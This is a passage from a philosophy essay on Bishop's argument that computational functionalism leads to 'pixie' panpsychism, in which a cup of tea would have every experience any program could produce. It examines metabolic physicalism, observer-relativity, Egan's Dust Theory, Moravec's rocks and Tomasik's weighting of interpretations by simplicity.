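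Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches only because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would say that in a living brain the physical process is what the experience consists of, so the pain does have effects. A functionalist can say the same about a robot, and the argument doesn't explain why this answer should apply only to brains.

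A computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose, but a computer simulating a calculator really does add. So the photosynthesis example is evidence against consciousness in a computer simulation only if we already know that consciousness is more like glucose than like addition.

*Computation Enables Action*, a LessWrong post, replies that there is nothing magical about biological brains. This doesn't count against Lerchner, who allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, but not because of its program. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full and tries to specify what kind of system a mapmaker must be.

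### Consciousness and metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto also endorse Lerchner's main claim, and argue that mechanistic accounts leave the observer in place. Mechanists require a computational description to match the parts and causes of a real mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that this makes the description a more accurate map of the mechanism, but still only a map. Evolution doesn't settle which description is correct, they argue, because natural selection favours mechanisms that keep organisms alive, and the AND/OR gate shows that one mechanism can have several computational descriptions. They add that "the right causal organisation" is an abstract type, so somebody has to determine which systems belong to it.

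Mechanists can answer that the gate shows only that names are arbitrary. The argument about types would also count against Bishop and Nasuto's own theory, because metabolism is a type too. Biologists had to define it, but yeast metabolised sugar before biologists existed. Bishop and Nasuto say that their theory identifies each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, rather than one type with another. But they still need the category of self-maintaining metabolism to say which processes are conscious.

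Bishop and Nasuto call their view metabolic physicalism. A living cell continually makes the parts that keep it alive, while a robot's parts come from a factory. The biologist Robert Rosen called the cell's kind of organisation closure to efficient causation, meaning roughly that the system itself produces the things that make its parts. Following the philosopher Mark Bickhard, Bishop and Nasuto argue that this gives an organism a stake in what happens to it. On this view, hunger matters to the body that has it, and a representation is correct if acting on it helps the organism to maintain itself. Tea doesn't maintain itself, so the theory implies that it isn't conscious, and the same goes for ordinary robots. The theory leaves open whether an artificial system with the right dynamics could be conscious.

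As evidence, they cite *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that contracts less often when something touches it repeatedly. It learns to do this through calcium signals and changes to its receptors, similar to the way synapses change during learning. They also describe a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons, which showed no sign of understanding or agency. *Stentor* shows that a cell can learn without a nervous system, but not that it feels anything or that its learning isn't a computation. The robot doesn't isolate the role of metabolism, because a culture in a dish also lacks most of the structure of a rat's brain.

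Rosen's student Aloisius Louie offered a proof that closure is all or nothing, and so can't be reached by gradually adding mechanical parts. Bishop and Nasuto use this to argue against the idea that a sufficiently complex machine would eventually become conscious. But the proof is about what it takes to be alive, and doesn't show that only living or self-maintaining systems can be conscious.

Critics also object that a thermostat and a neuron share much of their causal organisation, although the thermostat isn't conscious. Intrinsic computational functionalists can already answer this. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* gives the bimetallic strip, the part of many thermostats that bends with the temperature, as an example of something that fails its conditions. The strip responds reliably, but it has only one relevant variable, and the paper requires several that constrain one another.

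A better objection is that two systems could share all the relevant causal organisation even though only one had anything at stake. A functionalist might reply that having something at stake consists in what a system does, such as repairing damage and seeking energy. On that view, a robot that did these things well enough would have something at stake too. Bishop and Nasuto would disagree unless the robot also produced and maintained its own parts.

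According to Bishop and Nasuto, Chrisley objected in 2026 that computation might be an essential part of what makes a system conscious even if it isn't enough alone. Similarly, a McLaren can be an essential part of how a team wins a Grand Prix without guaranteeing the win. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car wins the race, not the description "McLaren". But this assumes that computation is only a description, which mechanists deny.

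### Does the tea argument need an observer?

In the tea argument, Bishop assumes that a robot has experiences because it runs a program, although he doesn't think that running a program is an intrinsic property of anything. This is consistent because the argument is a reductio, which starts by assuming what its author rejects. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction likewise starts by supposing that it is.

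Anyone who argues by reductio has to defend every premise except the one they aim to refute. Bishop therefore has to defend his first step, that computational states are never intrinsic to matter. A functionalist who rejects that step can avoid the conclusion about the tea without giving up functionalism.

Observer-relativity would also refute computational functionalism without any tea:

1. Whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on how an observer labels their states.
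2. What a system computes always depends on how an observer labels its states.
3. So being in pain can't consist in performing a computation.

This argument doesn't involve determinism, Putnam's theorem or unused branches. If its second premise is true, Bishop can reach the conclusion without the tea, which only illustrates it.

The tea example is more useful against a functionalist who says that a system performs a computation whenever a suitable mapping exists. Whether such a mapping exists doesn't depend on an observer, so this functionalist can reject the second premise. But a suitable mapping also exists for the tea, so they must accept that the tea performs the computation too.

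| What makes it true that a system runs a program | Difficulty for computational functionalism |
|---|---|
| An observer applies a suitable mapping | Pain would depend on the observer |
| A suitable mapping exists | The tea would run the program too |
| The system's own organisation fits the program | Neither of these, but functionalists must say which kinds of fit count |

Most of Bishop's opponents hold the third view. To refute it with observer-relativity, he would have to show that a system's organisation never favours one way of grouping its states over another. His AND/OR gate doesn't show this, because the two readings group the voltages in the same way. Shagrir's gate allows two groupings, but only because it responds differently to three ranges of voltage, and it still rules out many other groupings. For example, counting low and high as 1 and medium as 0 doesn't fit how the gate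 works, because two low inputs give a low output while a low and a high input give a medium one.

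## What kind of panpsychism would follow, and is it absurd?

If Bishop could answer every objection to treating the tea like the robot, his conclusion would be much stranger than "the tea is conscious" suggests. Over any period, the tea would have every experience that any program could produce in that time.

This is because pairing the tea's states with one run doesn't stop anyone from pairing the same states with a different run. Suppose somebody shows the robot a red or a blue card each second for ten seconds. The robot sees only one of the 1,024 possible series of cards, but the tea matches the runs the robot would have on all of them at once. The tea also matches runs of programs nobody has written, including programs for agony, so the reasoning that makes Bishop's tea happy would make it equally miserable.

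We can write E(P, x) for the experience that program P would produce on input x. The conclusion is then:

For every open system O, every program P and every input x: O has E(P, x)

The only property of O that matters is that it is open. A robot would have the same experiences whichever program it ran, and would keep having them when switched off. A human head would contain the same experiences whether the person was awake, under anaesthetic or dead. Half of the tea would have all the same experiences as the whole, and so would the tea and saucer together.

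The words "in that time" may not be much of a restriction. A mapping can divide one second of the tea's existence into as many slices as an hour of the robot's run requires. Unless experience depends on speed, the tea could have an hour's worth of experience in a second.

### Panpsychists who leave the tea out

The panpsychism that some philosophers defend is very different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, they hold that mentality is fundamental and present throughout nature, but they may attribute experience only to a rock's fundamental parts and not to the rock itself. On their view, experience is rich in humans, simpler in horses, simpler still in mice, and would be extremely basic in electrons. They don't claim that electrons have hopes or that a cup of tea sees red squares.

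Leibniz drew a similar distinction. According to the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, he thought that the world consists of mind-like units called monads. A living body has one monad that represents its point of view, but a heap of sand has none. So the heap has no mind, although it is made entirely of these mind-like units.

These panpsychists still have to explain why people have minds and heaps don't. Many think that simple experiences make up a human mind when matter is organised in the right way, and Chandaria and colleagues point out that organisation plays the same role in two related views. On one, basic matter has properties that can give rise to experience but aren't experiences themselves. On the other, the universe as a whole is conscious and individual minds are portions of it. The hardest problem for panpsychists who build minds from simple experiences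 is explaining how small experiences could combine into a large one. Pixie panpsychism avoids this problem, because each run of a program supplies a complete mind, but only by making organisation irrelevant to which minds a thing has.

Bishop discussed his argument in comments on SelfAwarePatterns' *Panpsychism and definitions of "consciousness"*, a blog post about his TEDx talk. He agreed with a reader that integrated information theory fits well with the argument if one accepts panpsychism. But under that theory, each system has a definite amount of consciousness that depends on its structure, and the tea would not have every possible experience.

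### Bishop's reasons for rejecting it

In 2004, Bishop gave one sentence of argument for the premise that panpsychism is implausible: it has come to seem so because we know so much about the physical world and many of us want to explain everything in physical terms. The 2005 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry had the same sentence, but added that the doctrine "retains some attractive and interesting features". The current entry describes a revival of panpsychism and calls its supporters a significant and growing minority of analytic philosophers.

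A widespread desire for physical explanations is weak evidence that panpsychism is false. It also counts mainly against views that make experience a basic ingredient of nature, which pixie panpsychism doesn't do. If computational functionalism is true, physical changes produce the tea's experiences in the same way that they produce a robot's. Someone who wants to explain everything physically could find this bizarre, but it adds nothing non-physical.

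A Conscious Entities post on a 2009 paper by Bishop makes the related complaint that he spends little time on why panpsychism is unacceptable. The post adds that plenty of people would treat the argument as another reason to believe panpsychism. They would need to be careful about which kind. Panpsychists usually argue that experience couldn't arise from wholly non-experiential matter, and that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself. Neither argument gives any reason to think that a cup of tea has a robot's experiences.

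Bishop is more candid in his comments on SelfAwarePatterns than in his papers. He calls the conclusion absurd "for me, but perhaps not everyone", and accepts that the argument has no force against people who are content with it. But he says they can no longer use computation to explain consciousness, because on their view consciousness is everywhere. He thinks this leaves them with a "quasi-religious" account of the mind.

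Strangeness alone wouldn't be a good enough reason to reject panpsychism. Its defenders point out that our sharing ancestors with apes is also strange, as is time passing more slowly for fast travellers. People accept these claims because they explain a great deal. Bishop's objection that pixie panpsychism explains nothing is therefore more serious than the objection that it is hard to believe.

He overstates it slightly. Computation could still explain why a person says "my head hurts", and what distinguishes a headache from the sight of red, since different programs would produce them. But it couldn't explain why this person has a headache and the teacup doesn't, because both would have one.

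This also weakens the case for computational functionalism. Scientists link pain to particular processes in the brain because people report pain when those processes occur. If every head contained every kind of pain all the time, the processes would explain why people report pain but not why the pain is there. Anyone who accepts the pixies because they believe in computational functionalism therefore loses much of the evidence that experience depends on what the brain does.

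### Could anyone have good reason to believe it?

The blogger Disagreeable Me, who is a computationalist but largely sympathetic to Bishop's argument, raises a further difficulty. If everything contains pixies, they have the vast majority of all experiences, so we are almost certainly pixies ourselves. A real world must still exist, but it might contain only two particles moving apart forever, since even they would pass through states that never repeat.

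This suggests an argument that pixie panpsychism undermines itself. Suppose Ann is looking at a cup of tea and has just read Putnam's proof.

1. If pixie panpsychism is true, every open system is having an experience exactly like Ann's.
2. Nothing in the experience shows Ann which system is having it.
3. Open systems vastly outnumber brains.
4. So Ann should think that she is almost certainly a pixie, whose experiences have no reliable connection with its surroundings.
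5. But her reasons for believing in pixies include facts about the world, such as the fact that ordinary objects never return to an earlier total state.
6. So if Ann accepts pixie panpsychism, she loses her reasons for accepting it.

The argument doesn't prove that pixie panpsychism is false. Ann could be a pixie in a world full of pixies, but she couldn't have good evidence that she was. She couldn't rely on pure reasoning either, because some of the programs would produce minds that reason badly and feel certain they have reasoned well.

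One reply is that a thought is about tea only if real tea helped to cause it. On this view, a pixie in a rock couldn't think about tea, so if Ann is thinking about tea, she isn't that pixie. But Ann can't tell from this whether she is thinking about tea or only having an experience that feels the same. Bishop's argument is about experiences, and the pixies would have all of those.

The fourth step also assumes that every occurrence of the experience counts equally. If Ann is in a room with 999 other objects, and each has the experience once, the chance that she is the person is 1 in 1,000. Counting every part of every object makes the chance far smaller. Someone who could justify giving pixies less weight than people would avoid this result.

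Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* describes the Dust Theory, on which causality is nothing more than correlations between states, so scattered dust could make up a mind. Answering questions about the novel, Egan argues that our universe is evidence against the theory, because it is far more orderly than it would need to be merely to contain observers. If every arrangement with observers in it existed, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world of uniform laws by billions to one.

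The robot's cards show why this applies to pixies too. Suppose a pixie remembers ten red cards in a row. There are programs and inputs for all 1,024 ways the next ten cards could go, and every card is red in only one of them. If all occur equally often, the pixie should expect the pattern to break almost at once, whereas in our experience patterns like the rising of the sun do not break.

A LessWrong post, *Getting over dust theory*, asks whether this is just a selection effect, since only a mind that remembers an orderly universe would raise the question. But raising the question requires only an orderly past, so if the order continues for another ten seconds, that is still evidence against the theory. Ten seconds later, though, Ann has only her memory that the order continued, and some pixies would have the same memory even though nothing of the kind had happened. Egan's evidence is therefore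 good for someone who already trusts their memory, but a believer in pixies has little reason to do so.

So Bishop has a better defence of his premise than the one he gave in 2004. It also doesn't count against ordinary panpsychism, because an electron with some very simple experience isn't having Ann's experience. But if the conclusion is unacceptable, we have reason to doubt every step towards it, including the claims that a single run is enough for experience and that any mapping will do. Bishop says on SelfAwarePatterns that neither of his published replies to Chalmers and Chrisley has fully satisfied him.

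### Moravec's rocks

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, accepted something very like pixie panpsychism before Bishop published his argument. Moravec starts with a simulated person in a simulated world, who has experiences whether or not anybody outside looks at the simulation. To look at it, an outsider needs a way to translate the computer's states into a view of the simulated world, and in principle a huge lookup table could do this. But with the right table, any process, even the passage of time, can be translated into any series of views. Moravec sees no principled way to accept some translations and reject others, so he allows them all, including one under which the jostling of atoms in a rock is the working of a self-aware mind.

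In *Existence as Ascription* (1999), he defended the first step with a story. An experimenter builds a conscious AI in a simulated world, along with a box that translates what it says. The experimenter then dies in an accident that also destroys the box. Years later, somebody finds the notes, builds a new box, and hears from the AI about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the AI was there all along because it observed itself.

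The story makes it plausible that a mind can exist even if no one can detect it. But the AI's computer was running a program the whole time, and the new box only had to translate its output. A box for a rock would already have to contain the story, as the tea's mapping does. Moravec acknowledges something similar when he compares the set of all interpretations to a library of all possible books. Finding a particular book takes as much effort as writing it, because the reader has to choose every letter. He still thinks the characters in the books can appreciate their own existence.

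That is possible only if minds don't depend on physical objects in the usual way, and Moravec accepts this. He is a Platonist, so he thinks mathematical objects exist independently of us and of matter. For him, a mind consists of abstract relationships, and a brain, a robot or a book is only a way of looking at it. Disagreeable Me similarly attributes consciousness to the algorithm itself. On this view, we needn't ask whether the tea has the robot's mind, because strictly speaking the robot doesn't have it either. Bishop's series of deletions also loses its force, since deleting instructions from a robot doesn't change the abstract algorithm.

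This response is consistent, but it gives up both the computational functionalism that Bishop attacked and Maudlin's starting point that experiences happen at particular times. An algorithm does not happen at any particular time, so it is unclear in what sense Sam's toothache could begin at 12:05 and end when the dentist arrives.

Moravec also draws a disturbing moral conclusion. If all possible suffering already exists in the abstract, someone who runs a simulation full of people in pain is only looking at that suffering, and isn't necessarily more wicked than a novelist who writes unhappy characters. He thinks cruelty to people matters more than cruelty to video game characters because it has lasting consequences in the world we go on living in, not because people are more real. Many would consider this a better reason to reject his view than what it implies about rocks.

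He also needs to explain why we find ourselves in such an orderly world. He argues that although we exist in many possible universes, we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest, just as people come across the number 5 more often than 53783425456 because fewer digits have to be right. This would answer Egan, but it is an additional assumption, because the claim that every interpretation is equally real gives no reason to expect the simple ones more often.

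### Giving the tea a very small weight

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, builds simplicity in from the start. He proposes counting every interpretation of a physical system but giving contrived ones less weight. If V is the moral value of a computation, and w is the weight of the interpretation i on which the system performs it, then:

Moral value of the system = sum over all i of V(computation under i) × w(i)

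One of Tomasik's suggestions is to make the weight w proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the system's states into those of the computation. Each additional bit halves the weight. He would also reduce w if the system is unreliable or would respond wrongly to other inputs, but he shares Bishop's doubts about strictly requiring correct responses to them.

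Suppose the shortest translation from the tea to the robot's run has to include the robot's program and its recorded input, which take up one megabyte, or eight million bits. Suppose also that a thousand bits are enough to say how the robot's own voltages correspond to its states. The robot's interpretation then has roughly 10 to the power 2.4 million times the weight of the tea's. Even if every atom in the known universe were a cup of tea, all the cups together would have practically no weight compared with one robot.

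If we could treat the weights as chances, we could also answer the argument about Ann, because she could be almost certain that she was a person. But 10^80 atoms form 2^(10^80) different collections. If each collection counted as a separate system, there would be enough of them to outweigh the penalty for contrived mappings, so the weights would also have to penalise contrived ways of choosing the system.

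Tomasik adds a practical reason for ignoring pixies. If Ann decides to drink the tea, her body will probably drink it. A wall that matched her thoughts up to that point will almost certainly stop matching them at the next step. Her choices have predictable effects only if she is a person, so she may as well act as if she is one.

It is harder to say what a tiny weight means for an experience. The tea would match the program for a severe toothache, so a tiny weight can't mean that its toothache is very faint. Disagreeable Me objects more generally that a mind like ours can't half-exist. Tomasik avoids the problem because he doesn't think there is a deep fact about which things are conscious. He compares being conscious to being a table. Someone could trace the outline of a table inside any large block of stone, but nobody concludes from this that tables have nothing to do with shape. We call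 some things tables because it is natural to see them that way, and he thinks the same is true of minds. This comparison is harder to accept for anyone who believes there is always a fact about whether a toothache is occurring.

Pruss (2018) considers a stricter proposal, under which a system thinks only if the mapping is short enough. He objects that any cut-off would be arbitrary. He also imagines a world just like ours down to the level of atoms, but in which electrons depend in a very complicated way on smaller things. The mapping from the smallest things to a person's thoughts would then be very long, so people there might not count as thinking, although they would behave exactly as we do. Tomasik's weights need no cut-off, and they also make Pruss's second problem less serious. The complicated physics would lengthen the mappings for people and for tea by about the same amount, so people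 would still have greater weight than tea.

Weighting by simplicity raises a different problem, because the interpretations that get the most weight are of very simple computations. For example, if we call everything the tea does before noon "state 1" and everything afterwards "state 2", the tea implements a machine that changes state once. Tomasik says that such computations may have so little value that they hardly matter, but he also takes seriously the possibility that together they matter more than human minds, because they occur everywhere in physics. On his view, the interpretation that gives the tea the robot's happiness has negligible weight, and most of what remains is a vast number of computations too simple to be happy. This is closer to philosophers' panpsychism than to Bishop's pixies.
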